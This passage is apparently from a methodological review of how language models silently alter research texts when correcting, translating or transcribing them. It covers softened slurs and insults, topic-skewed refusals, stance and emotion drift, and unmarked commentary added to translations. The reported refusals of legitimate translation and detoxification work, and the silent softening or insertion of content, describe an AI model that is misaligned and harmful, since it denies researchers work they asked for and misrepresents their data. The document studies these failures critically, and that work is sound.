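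Their count of articles ("a", "an" and "the") suggests that authors are not simply converging on native English. Before 2016, Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors used fewer articles than French, German and Italian ones, as one would expect from their languages. In the latest period, the Europeans' use fell sharply toward the East Asian level. If authors had only been correcting their English, the East Asian authors' use should have risen toward the European level instead.

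A linguist who collects learners' English today may therefore be collecting source texts that translation software or a chatbot has already standardised.

### How much a narrower request helps

Malik and Awan also asked the model to correct only grammar and spelling. On the blogs, this lowered the simpler attribution system's score by 5 points, compared with 38.5 for the full rewrite. On the emails, the score fell by 3.7 points, which could be chance, compared with 28.7 for the full rewrite. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, grammar edits without expert comments also changed much less than the rewrites did. Since the two experiments agree even though one measured authorship and the other meaning, it is fairly safe to say that asking for corrections does less damage than asking for a better text.

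Correcting a text still removes some of the writer's style, because some of that style consists of mistakes. An older kind of grammar checker, which doesn't generate a new text, lowered LUAR's accuracy on the blogs by 15 points.

Asking a model to preserve the author's voice in a rewrite seems to work less well than asking it to change less. Malik and Awan found that such an instruction reduced the loss on the simpler system but left most of the loss on LUAR. Similarly, van Nuenen found that it removed only about a third of the average change in style. He suggests that these instructions are better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. In his experiment, they cut the effect on emotion words by about 55%, but on first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. Researchers who need to count first-person pronouns would do better not to have a model reword the text.

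The amount of stylistic change also depends on the model. When van Nuenen asked for an improved story, GPT-5.4 changed the 13 style features by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.45. A team that switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini halfway through a project would more than double the average change in style, even with the same instruction.

Gehring and Paaßen (2025) found in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* that AI-writing detectors do badly on human essays that a model has corrected or rewritten. A researcher who receives a corpus described as "lightly corrected" therefore can't easily verify that description from the texts alone.

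## Softening of insults, slurs and profanity

In experiments on hostile text, models that reword an insult tend to make it milder. Softening here means replacing insulting, obscene or hostile wording with milder wording, and its extent varies greatly between models and instructions. The evidence is clearer than it is for essays, because the effect of polishing on an essay's calmness depends on how one measures it.

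An open refusal does less harm than silent softening, because a team can see the gap and work out how much it could affect the results. Suppose a team has a model translate 1,000 messages sent to politicians, and the model refuses 75. If the other 925 translations are faithful and coders find severe abuse in 150 of them, the true total lies between 150 and 225. If the model had softened those 75 messages instead, the team would have 1,000 fluent translations and a count of 150, with no sign that the count might be too low.

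*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that 16 of 17,495 translations from African American English into standard English failed. A safety filter blocked ten, five came with unwanted commentary and one was empty. Such failures are easy to count, but the count does not show how many of the other 17,479 translations were milder than their sources.

### Paraphrasing slurs

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested how a model handles offensive text when the prompt doesn't mention tone. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language, mainly racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms, and found 23,347 web sentences that used them. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each sentence three times, given only the instruction "Paraphrase the following sentence" and the sentence itself. Of the 70,041 results,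 232 were outright refusals, about 0.3%.

In one source sentence, the writer greeted the reader with a homophobic slur. The three paraphrases began "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". All three removed the insult and the evidence of which group the writer was insulting.

Ten native English speakers with experience of teaching or research in linguistics then rated a sample of 1,250 source sentences and one paraphrase of each. The scale had four levels: 1 for formal or polite, 2 for informal, 3 for derogatory (insulting or demeaning) and 4 for taboo (profane or obscene). For the source sentences at each level, the team calculated an average shift:

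shift = average of (level of the paraphrase − level of the source)

A taboo sentence whose paraphrase is informal contributes 2 − 4 = −2. If every paraphrase kept its source's level, the shift would be 0.

| Level of the source | Average shift | Paraphrases at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| 2. Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| 3. Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| 4. Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% |

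Just over half of the taboo sentences became merely informal. Inconsistent rating could explain some of this drop, since a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But inconsistent rating alone would produce about as many upward moves as downward ones, and Bowker's test ruled out such a balance.

The raters did not know which sentences were paraphrases, but each rater's batch contained both the source and its paraphrase, so some may have guessed.

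The scale also mixes obscenity with hostility, which is a bigger problem for researchers. "That was fucking brilliant" is taboo but friendly, while "people like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" is hostile but contains no rude words. The shift of −1.7 therefore measures how much coarse language disappeared, which only partly reflects a loss of hostility. A paraphraser also has to find different words, and few slurs have an equally strong synonym, so human paraphrasers might have softened the sentences too, but the experiment didn't include any.

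The results also suggest that a team shouldn't rely on another small model to detect the softening. Ferrara and colleagues asked six models with downloadable weights to rate the same sentences, and the models matched the linguists' ratings only 35% to 52% of the time. By Qwen 2.5's ratings, taboo sentences fell by just 0.6 levels.

### Polishing hostile comments

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, come closer to measuring lost hostility. They used online comments that people had already rated for toxicity, and trained a classifier to predict those ratings from the source texts. Four models then polished other comments, and the classifier scored both versions. The share of the toxicity signal that survived is a ratio of two correlations:

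signal kept = correlation with human ratings after polishing / correlation before polishing

When Llama-3.1-8B polished the comments, the correlation fell from 0.830 to 0.345, which is 42% of its original value. The table compares that model with Qwen3-14B under four requests. "Changed" is the share of the source's tokens that the model did not keep.

| Request | Llama: changed | Llama: signal kept | Qwen: changed | Qwen: signal kept |
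|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar only | 6% | 98% | 3% | 100% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 2% | 100% |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 36% | 42% | 10% | 94% |
| Make more professional | 63% | 28% | 29% | 60% |

When asked only to polish, Llama removed the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, and Qwen from 26%. In one comment, Llama removed both the insult and any mention of a person to blame, changing "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

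Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss of toxicity signal. When Chen and Chen used older translation programs to translate the comments into German and back, 21% of the tokens changed but 92% of the toxicity signal survived. Llama's edits were also selective, keeping 98% of the topic signal and all of the sentiment signal.

After Llama polished the comments, the classifier's scores fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth and by 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. The shift is far from constant, so it does not cancel out of comparisons.

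Chen and Chen also trained a new classifier on polished texts, a test that Sourati and colleagues did not run in their work on authors' traits. Retraining recovered 39% of the lost correlation for toxicity. Part of the drop therefore came from a mismatch between the old classifier and the new wording, but most of it remained. Some comments that had differed in hostility read almost the same after polishing.

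These figures may overstate what happens in research, because the prompt was "Please polish this message before I send it", which is partly a request for tact. A researcher who asks for a clean transcript isn't planning to send it as a message. The experiment also used models as readers, although people rated the toxicity.

### Which texts models refuse

Refusal rates depend heavily on the model, the task and the texts. In Kot, Koszowski and colleagues' *MultiSlav* (2025), GPT-3.5 failed to translate 0.55% of ordinary test sentences and PaLM-2, an old Google model, 0.12%. All the failures involved sensitive subjects such as drugs, sex or explosives. One sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but a filter blocked its translation into Czech. A team translating a survey into two languages could therefore find different sentences missing from each version.

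In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hate speech while preserving its meaning. The models refused about 3% to 32% of requests, depending on the model and the dataset. The true refusal rates are probably lower, because the count includes replies that completed the task but added moral advice.

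Which texts models refuse matters more to researchers than how many they refuse. Models tended to refuse the more toxic texts, and they refused texts on some subjects more often than others. Im and colleagues divided each subject's share of the refusals by its share of all the texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Models were thus about twice as likely to refuse a text about nationality as one about gender and sex (1.63 / 0.81). A study that dropped the refused texts would underestimate xenophobic abuse relative to sexist abuse.

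### What this does to research on hostile language

A slur both insults people and identifies the group they belong to. Most definitions of hate speech require an attack on a particular group, so if a model has replaced the slur with "individual", a coder who reads "Hello, individual" has no grounds for calling it hate speech. The study would then underestimate how common hate speech is, and which groups it undercounts would depend on which slurs the model replaces.

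Studies of harassment often focus on the worst messages, which softening and refusals affect most. Chen and Chen simulated a toxicity ranking of comments in which Llama had polished a random half. Of the truly most toxic comments, the top tenth of the ranking included 73% of those the model had left alone but only 6% of those it had polished. Similarly, if a research team sent only its foreign-language messages through a model, harassers who wrote in English could dominate the top of its ranking because their messages were unedited.

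Reclaimed slurs raise a different problem, since there may be no hostility to remove. Suppose a gay man says in an interview that "us old queers looked after each other", and the model returns "older members of the LGBT community looked after each other". The edit might help a study that measures hostility with a simple word list, which would have counted "queers" as an insult. But it would ruin a study of how people talk about their own identity, because the speaker's choice of word was the data. Ferrara and colleagues' scale has no category for friendly uses of a slur, so it can't measure how often models remove them.

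Polishing may preserve political anger better than insults. Llama's polishing kept 93% of the signal for the intensity of emotions in tweets, but 42% for toxicity in comments. It could therefore be fairly safe to use in a study of how strongly voters feel, but not in one of how they insult their opponents.

Softening could still distort comparisons between voters. If one person writes "the bastards shut our hospital" and another writes "the minister's indifference to the sick is unforgivable", softening would probably change only the first answer. If one party's supporters swear more, softening would make them look more civil than they are, even if both sides are equally angry. In the error model, this is a group shift, d.

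### Do instructions or specialised models solve the problem?

Researchers can try to prevent softening by telling the model to keep insults or by using a model built for translation. Some teams already give such instructions, including one that prompted a model to keep vulgar wording for a Polish corpus of moral language. According to thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's published rules say its models should comply with requests to transform sensitive content. That policy is about refusals, though, and a model can comply with a request while softening the text.

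The table above partly supports the reply. Asking for only grammar corrections preserved almost all of the toxicity signal in both models. Asking the models to keep the exact tone worked perfectly with Qwen, which changed almost nothing, and that is probably what a researcher wants. With Llama, the same request still lost more than a third of the signal.

Translation is harder, because every word has to change. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had three models translate social media posts and forum comments between English, French and German. By default, Gemma-2-9B tended to replace swear words with softer ones. It translated a French complaint about a "casse couille" (roughly "pain in the arse") awakening as "a rough awakening". When given twelve guidelines, including one to translate profanity without censorship, it wrote "a shitty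 wake-up". The two versions scored almost the same on a standard automatic measure of translation quality, at 72.7 and 73.0 out of 100.

However, the guidelines sometimes led Gemma to add swear words that had no basis in the source, which would inflate a measure of hostility. Llama-3.1-8B also refused more texts with the guidelines (up to 8%) than without them (at most 3%). Nishimwe and colleagues suspect the instruction about profanity, but they didn't test it separately from the other eleven.

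Chen and Chen found the opposite with the same model. Asking Llama to preserve the exact tone cut its refusals of toxic comments from 7.5% to 1.1%. The tasks differed, but so did the wording of the requests. Chen and Chen's request mentioned tone, attitude and emotional intensity, while the other mentioned profanity and censorship. Describing what the model should preserve without naming the offensive material may be safer, though two experiments on one small model are weak evidence for this.

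Models trained specifically for translation refuse less often. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, used translation into English to find toxic posts in 17 languages. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on translation examples reduced its refusals in every language. Annotators checked a sample of texts that the standard version had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. But toxicity detection improved in only 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of text on the web.

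The same study has some of the best evidence that translation can preserve hostility. In 13 of 16 languages, translating posts into English and classifying them there worked better than using ready-made classifiers for the original language. That would be unlikely if translation removed most of the toxic wording. But the classifiers only had to separate toxic posts from harmless ones, so a vicious post that translation softened into a rude one could still be correctly classified as toxic.

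*Omnilingual MT* (2026) likewise reports that its translation systems, and the two systems it compared them with, preserved the toxicity of their sources. However, it flagged translations only if they were more toxic than their sources, so it would not have detected softening.

Specialised models can also be harder to instruct. In Nishimwe and colleagues' experiment, the translation model Tower-7B did not show Llama's pattern of refusals, but its output hardly changed when they added the guidelines. A researcher who dislikes how such a model handles swearing may have to retrain it.

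The reply is therefore largely right about refusals and light corrections, but the evidence on softening in translation and fuller rewriting is mixed. That evidence is also old for this field. Even Chen and Chen's experiment, published in November 2026, used models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 14 billion parameters. Today's leading models follow instructions much better and would probably keep an insult if told to, but no published study seems to have measured how often they soften one without that instruction.

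## Translating survey answers and political texts

Silent edits are harder to spot in a translation than in a corrected text because every word has changed, and often nobody on the research team can read the source text. Machine translation usually preserves a text's topic, and probably much of its moral content too. The evidence on stance, emotion and certainty is less reassuring, and some of it suggests that translations drift toward wording typical of the target language.

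### Choices no translator can avoid

Grammar forces translators to make some choices. A Finnish patient who writes "hän ei kuunnellut" about her doctor hasn't said whether the doctor is a man or a woman, but an English translator has to write "he didn't listen", "she didn't listen" or the vaguer "they didn't listen". If a model picks "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, a study of how patients talk about men and women in medicine will partly measure the model's pronoun choices.

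Translating into German raises the same problem with job titles. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, Sorato and Zavala-Rojas had GPT-4o mini translate 26 items from European social surveys. Experienced translators had translated "skilled manual worker" as "Facharbeiter/in", which covers men and women, but the model used the masculine form, "Facharbeiter".

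Translating German into English can erase the tone carried by forms of address. A German who addresses a minister as "du" instead of the polite "Sie" is probably being rude on purpose. English has only "you", so the rudeness disappears unless the translator adds it somewhere else. A study of abuse sent to politicians would then miss it.

Political terms may have no neutral equivalent. Suppose an Israeli respondent uses the Hebrew for "Judea and Samaria", the biblical names for the territory that most English speakers call the West Bank. Translating the term as "West Bank" removes a sign of the respondent's politics, while "Judea and Samaria" keeps it but may strike an English-speaking coder as more pointed than the Hebrew was. This example supports the view of Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, in *ETHICA-MT*, that translation is "a fundamentally value-laden process".

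Only changes that the target language doesn't force should count as silent edits, because a translator can't be blamed for the others. If the target language has an equally strong insult and the model uses a milder one, that is an edit. Some cases are harder to judge, because the word that looks closest to the original may differ from it in strength. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas found that the model translated "extremely important" with "extrem", which in German often suggests excess, while the human translators chose "äußerst".

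Models tend to resolve ambiguities without telling the user. In the recipe experiment by Gorovaia and colleagues, the requests hinted at a target language without naming it. Across 15,680 responses, the eight models mostly chose a language themselves, although it would have been sensible to ask which one the user meant. For requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, Russian was among the languages that all eight models chose. When the recipe was for pancakes, which gave no hint of the kind a national dish would, each model's choices were even more concentrated on the language it chose most often. Short survey answers also give a model little context, so it may fall back on its defaults there too.

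The experiment recorded which language the models picked and whether they explained the choice. It did not check whether the recipes were correct, so it is not evidence that models distort what they translate.

### Topics and the Pew comparison

Political scientists have used machine translation for more than a decade to put speeches, manifestos and social media posts into one language, usually English, so they can analyze them all with the same method. Software that sorts European Parliament speeches by topic gives much the same results for machine translations as for the Parliament's professional ones, and free, downloadable translation models do about as well as commercial services. Downloadable models also let other researchers repeat the translation later, whereas a commercial service may have changed by then. But much of the later testing compares one machine translation with another,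 which can't reveal a shift that both share.

Pew Research Center ran one of the few direct tests of machine translation on open-ended survey answers, as a follow-up to its survey on meaning in life. It had professional translations for a random 10% of the non-English answers. Pew ran the same answers through Google Translate, had its researchers code the results, and compared these codes with the ones its researchers had given the professional translations. It also checked the codes that professional translators had assigned after reading the answers in the original language against the same benchmark.

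The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Pew's researchers, reading Google Translate | Professional translators, reading the original |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Greek answers | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Korean answers | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Code for "don't know" or refused | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Code for service and civic engagement | 0.56 | 0.73 |

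The overall figures are close, but they slightly overstate Google Translate's performance. Pew's own researchers had also set the benchmark, so differences in how two organisations apply a codebook could lower only the other score.

Machine translation turned one Greek answer into "No supply matter matter data of the statements we are". A professional translated it as saying that nothing satisfied the respondent, given the situation people were living in. This error was not silent, because any reader can see that the translation failed. A subtler problem was the word "none", which Google Translate used in many answers. The researchers often couldn't tell whether a person had nothing that gave life meaning or had declined to answer. Coding the first kind of answer as a refusal would make a country look more contented than it is.

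A current language model would be very unlikely to produce the garbled Greek, but it might well turn an ambiguous "none" into a fluent sentence, and readers would not know that the original was ambiguous. Pew's test also covered topics but not hostility or certainty, the qualities that matter most for value-laden edits. Few later studies seem to have compared open survey answers directly with their translations, and most of the newer evidence comes from social media, parliaments and fiction.

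### Fifty thousand moral posts in Polish

The strongest evidence in favour of translation by language models comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026). The study concerns moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Grief over children separated from their families at a border, for instance, counts as care. Researchers had already labelled large collections of English posts with these categories, but no such collection existed for any Slavic language.

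Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 labelled posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for about 200 dollars. The posts covered everyday moral dilemmas, American and French politics, protest movements and a hurricane, and some came from a set originally collected for research on hate speech. Each Polish post kept the labels of its English source.

Another run of Claude Sonnet then judged about 200 translations from each of the ten sets. It found no problems in 94.6% of them, minor faults such as softened tone, inconsistent slang and formatting slips in 3.9%, and serious errors such as reversed meanings in 1.5%. Even in the hate speech set, where insults are common, it found no problems in 94% of the translations.

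Skórski also trained classifiers to detect each moral concern, one on the English posts and one on the Polish. To compare them, he used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of labelled posts a classifier catches against its share of false alarms, at every possible cut-off. The area under it has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random post that has the label than to a random post that doesn't:

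AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose three posts about care get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three posts not about care get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a care post and a non-care post, the care post scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

| Moral concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
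|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small. The largest in the table, for authority on Twitter, is about 6% of the English classifier's advantage over guessing. Across the individual sets, the median gap was 0.018 and the largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. Translation may not account for all of these gaps, because the network that turned the posts into numbers may handle English better than Polish.

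This result is convincing for someone who wants to train a Polish moral classifier, as Skórski did, but it is weaker support for translating interviews or survey answers before comparing people.

### How far the Polish result reaches

The prompt was much better than most researchers would write. Skórski instructed the model to preserve slang, vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression exactly, and had refined the prompt over several rounds on samples of the posts. The results therefore show what a careful prompt can achieve, and may not hold for a plain "translate this into Polish".

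The prompt may even have made the translations more vulgar. In its worked example for Twitter, the English tweet ended with "smh" ("shaking my head") and the Polish version with "no kurwa", a strong obscenity. In one of the actual translations, the neutral "sleeping with her" became a coarse Polish verb closer to "screwing". A study of vulgarity would need to check for added swearing as well as softening.

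A further weakness is that the judge came from the same model family as the translator, so it may share the translator's errors about which Polish word matches an English insult. Skórski describes the judge's scores as validated by humans, which reduces this concern, but the scores fit poorly with the classifier results. The judge rated tweets about Hurricane Sandy and the American election among the cleanest, at 96.5%, yet they had some of the largest AUROC losses (up to 0.038).

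The experiment also translated from English into Polish, while comparative researchers mostly translate into English. The results may carry over to that direction, or may be better, but the problem is different. The experiment didn't include Polish speakers' own slang and moral vocabulary, because every post was written in English and kept the label given to the English version. Skórski attributes the larger losses for authority to the way Polish discourse expresses it. This is hard to accept because no Polish author or annotator took part. The loss has to come from the translation or from how the classifier handles Polish.

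The translations also kept some clues to the labels in English. The model had instructions to leave hashtags untranslated, along with Reddit abbreviations such as "NTA" ("not the asshole"), which is itself a moral verdict. A classifier can use these clues in either version, however well the model translated the rest.

Two classifiers can have the same AUROC but different average scores. In the example with six posts, subtracting 0.2 from every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.78. But the average falls by 0.2, and the number of posts above a cut-off of 0.5 drops from three to one. A researcher measuring how common care is would therefore get very different answers from two classifiers with the same AUROC.

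Translation can distort a comparison in the same way. If it lowered the care score of every Black Lives Matter tweet by 0.1 and left the All Lives Matter scores unchanged, the gap between the two sets' average scores would change by 0.1, but the AUROC within each set would stay the same.

Training a separate classifier for each language also hides consistent changes. If a model turned every "fucking disgrace" into "disgrace", the Polish classifier could learn to associate the milder word with the same label. In Chen and Chen's polishing experiment, retraining recovered part of the lost toxicity signal in this way. A team that scores its source texts and translations on a common scale cannot compensate for the changes like this.

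*Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) gives another reason not to generalise from Polish. It found that the cultural similarity of the two languages strongly affects whether a text keeps its label, and that language models can make the drift worse by drawing on their cultural knowledge. A model may replace what the author wrote with what people in the target culture would say. Skórski reasonably expects the Polish result to extend to other Slavic languages, but it is little evidence about translation between, say, English and Korean.

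### Stance

Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, tested whether translation changes a text's stance, which is the position it takes for or against something. They found that none of twelve multilingual models reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested.

One of their tools was McNemar's test, which suits the problem well because it ignores texts whose stance stayed the same and looks only at those that switched. If b texts moved from "against" to "for", and c texts moved the other way, the statistic is

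(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 60 of 1,000 texts switched sides in translation. If 30 went each way, the statistic is 0, and the errors look like noise. If 40 moved toward "for" and 20 toward "against", it is 6.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Both translations would be 94% accurate overall, but only the second would shift a poll's result. Shafiabadi and Yvon note that BLEU and COMET, two standard measures of translation quality, prioritise similarity and adequacy rather than stance.

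"None reliably" is a demanding standard. If a team ran a test at the 5% level in ten directions, a perfectly faithful model would fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. Still, it is very unlikely that all twelve models failed by chance. The finding doesn't mean that most translations get the stance wrong. A model may well be safe in the direction a researcher needs, but she would have to test that direction to know.

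### Parties and languages

If a model translates some parties' speeches worse than others', a comparison of the parties will be distorted even if the model has no bias for or against their views. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) looked for such differences in translations of 23,386 sentences from European Parliament debates in 2011. The study had five models translate each sentence in all 420 directions between 21 languages, then used BLEU and COMET to score the results against the official translations.

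Because these scores aren't comparable between language pairs, Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair, giving 0 points to the worst translated and 7 to the best. Equal treatment would give each group an average of about 3.5. The first two columns below give the range over the five models, and the last gives the BLEU scores (out of 100) for Llama-3.1-70B's translations into English.

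| Political group | Rank points, COMET | Rank points, BLEU | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Left | 0.3–0.9 | 1.1–1.4 | 39.8 |
| Greens | 1.1–1.6 | 3.4–3.8 | 39.9 |
| Social democrats | 5.2–5.8 | 4.8–5.2 | 41.6 |
| Liberals | 4.5–5.3 | 4.7–5.1 | 41.1 |
| Centre-right | 5.8–6.7 | 4.4–5.2 | 41.3 |
| Conservatives | 3.2–4.3 | 3.0–4.2 | 40.1 |
| Eurosceptic right | 3.4–4.5 | 2.8–3.3 | 41.5 |
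| Non-attached | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5–2.2 | 39.8 |

The social democrats, the liberals and the centre-right did best with every model and by both measures, while the United Left and the members outside any group were always among the three worst. The pattern is not a simple lean to the left or right. The Greens' result depends heavily on the measure, as they were close to 3.5 by BLEU but near the bottom by COMET.

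Ranks exaggerate the differences, because a group that always came last by a tiny margin would still get 0. In the last column, the best and worst groups are less than two points apart. The gap between languages is much wider, with the same model's translations into English scoring 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian. For a team comparing answers from Spain and Lithuania, the language gap is probably a more serious problem than differences by party.

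Lerner and Yvon also found that topic had a separate effect, so some of the gap between parties may reflect what each party talks about. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model softened anything. Their results are good evidence that translation errors can depend on who is speaking, but they don't establish that the translations are politically slanted.

### Loaded terms and added comments

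In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) had three models translate controversial texts between Hebrew and English. The texts contained terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4's wording shifted politically to the left when it translated into English and to the right when it translated into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source texts.

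ChatGPT-4 may have drifted toward the vocabulary common in each target language, since "West Bank" is the ordinary term in English news and "Judea and Samaria" is common in Hebrew. This fits the result better than a fixed political leaning, which should have pushed the texts the same way in both directions of translation, but the experiment didn't prove it. All three models are also old by now, and two of them did fairly well, so the finding is better evidence for the need to check a particular model than for a conclusion about models in general.

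In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov wrote the prompts in Russian in one conversation and in Ukrainian in another, each time asking the model to translate the statement and then analyse it. Gorovaia and colleagues cite the study as evidence about translation, but its main finding concerns something else.

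The two analyses agreed on most of the facts but differed in their judgments. The Russian analysis described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" that "substitutes for the people's mandate", while the Ukrainian analysis described them as a professional, pro-Western civic elite that restrained those in power from below. These are the model's own commentaries, so they don't show that it slanted the translated statement. With one document and one conversation per language, some of the contrast could also be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a researcher who asks for a translation and a summary together may get an interpretation that depends on the language of the request.

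However, the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, reports that language models often insert clarifying statements into translations without marking them as notes. In its example, a model translating a Russian government statement about removing Nazis from Ukraine might add that the claim is false and serves to justify an invasion. The addition is true, but in a search of the translated speeches, it would make the Russian government appear to admit that its claim is propaganda. GDELT doesn't give a figure for how often this happens.

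*Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, another GDELT post, contrasts models that refuse to translate some texts because of such values with older systems, which it describes as translating everything neutrally. The older systems may have translated whatever they received, but work on emotional language makes it doubtful that they did so neutrally.

### Emotion and certainty

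Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, studied Google Translate rather than a language model. They counted positive, negative and epistemic words (those expressing a speaker's view or degree of certainty) in Russian transcripts of presidential press conferences at international summits, the Kremlin's official English versions and machine translations.

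The Russian transcripts used fewer emotive words than is normal for Russian. The human and machine translations both used about as many as is normal for English, so the originals' unusual restraint was lost. The human translators used more synonyms than the source contained, while Google Translate repeated the same few words. In three classic Russian novels, this difference was statistically significant for epistemic words. Using a narrower set of words for "I suppose", "I'm convinced" and everything between would make a measure of how certain people are less precise.

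The summit transcripts contain only about 12,000 Russian words, and the baseline for normal usage came from media texts in Russian but from books in English, so the comparison is uneven. The result still fits the Hebrew one, because in both cases the translation moved toward what is typical of the target language.

Language models have introduced their own changes when translating fiction. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared Italian translations of passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. In the published human translation, 33.3% of the words they counted matched a dictionary of emotion words, compared with 33.0% for GPT-3.5, 32.7% for GPT-4 and 31.4% for a Mistral model. These differences are tiny, but similar averages can easily hide larger differences in individual passages, and the translations differed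 mostly in the most emotional ones.

Castaldo and colleagues then had two smaller systems translate a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English. Both tended to produce more emotion words than the source had, and the shifts were modest but statistically significant. The excess may be partly an artefact. The dictionary used for this test was built for English and later adapted to Italian, so it probably matches more emotion words in English text. Comparing the two systems' English outputs avoids this problem. The outputs were similar on calm passages and differed on emotional ones, and TowerPlus, the language model of the pair, used more words for trust, surprise and anticipation than the other system.

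If translations do drift toward the norms of the target language, the drift distorts comparisons most when a team translates only some of its texts. Suppose a team asks Russians and Americans how they feel about their governments, then translates the Russian answers into English and leaves the American ones unchanged. Only the Russian answers would move toward typical English wording, and the two countries would look more alike than they are.

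## Cleaning transcripts of speech

Respondents in interviews and phone surveys answer in speech, and turning that speech into a readable transcript usually takes two steps. Speech recognition software converts it to text, and then a person or a language model tidies the text, sometimes correcting the grammar as well.

A team that keeps the raw transcript can compare it with the tidied version. Some newer systems transcribe and tidy in a single step, so they need not produce a raw transcript. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a speech recogniser built on a large language model. Depending on the instruction, it produces either a verbatim transcript or a polished version directly from the audio. Alibaba lists interviews among the intended uses.

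The polishing mode removes fillers such as "um", collapses stutters and unnecessary repetitions, and tidies punctuation and formatting. When speakers correct themselves, it keeps only the corrected version, on the grounds that this was their "final intent". According to a caption, it also normalises sentence structure, which could mean anything from splitting a long sentence to rewriting the speaker's grammar.

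Alibaba trained this mode partly on real recordings paired with transcripts that a text-only language model had polished, so the recogniser learned to imitate that model's edits. A filter removed examples in which the polishing had lost meaning or added unsupported content.

On an internal five-point scale, polishing raised readability from 2.53 to 3.44. Transcripts polished during transcription scored 3.44 for faithfulness, compared with 3.47 when a second model rewrote the raw transcript in a separate step. Merging the steps seems to reduce faithfulness very little, but both scores are for polished text, so they don't show how much polishing itself reduces it. A researcher who has kept the recording can still get a literal transcript by transcribing it again with polishing switched off.

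### One utterance, three transcripts

Suppose a patient describes a visit to her clinic. The table shows an invented sentence from the interview at three levels of cleaning.

| Version | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | Um, I, I went Tuesday, no, Wednesday, and the nurse ain't tell me nothing. |
| Lightly cleaned | I went Tuesday, no, Wednesday, and the nurse ain't tell me nothing. |
| Fully polished | I went on Wednesday, and the nurse didn't tell me anything. |

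A study of patients' complaints would code all three versions as a complaint about poor communication, and the polished version is the quickest to read. If the team asked the model to remove fillers and said so in its methods section, removing "um" is not a silent edit, but changing "ain't tell me nothing" to "didn't tell me anything" is, unless the instruction mentioned grammar.

### Fillers, repetitions and self-repairs

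Removing fillers ruins a study of hesitation. A psychologist might want to know whether people pause more before answering a question about abortion than one about parking, but a polished transcript omits every "um". Draxler, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Technology Services for Oral History Research*, point out that discourse analysis depends on pauses and disfluencies, while developers generally train large speech models to suppress them. Medical researchers also use disfluencies to look for early signs of cognitive decline.

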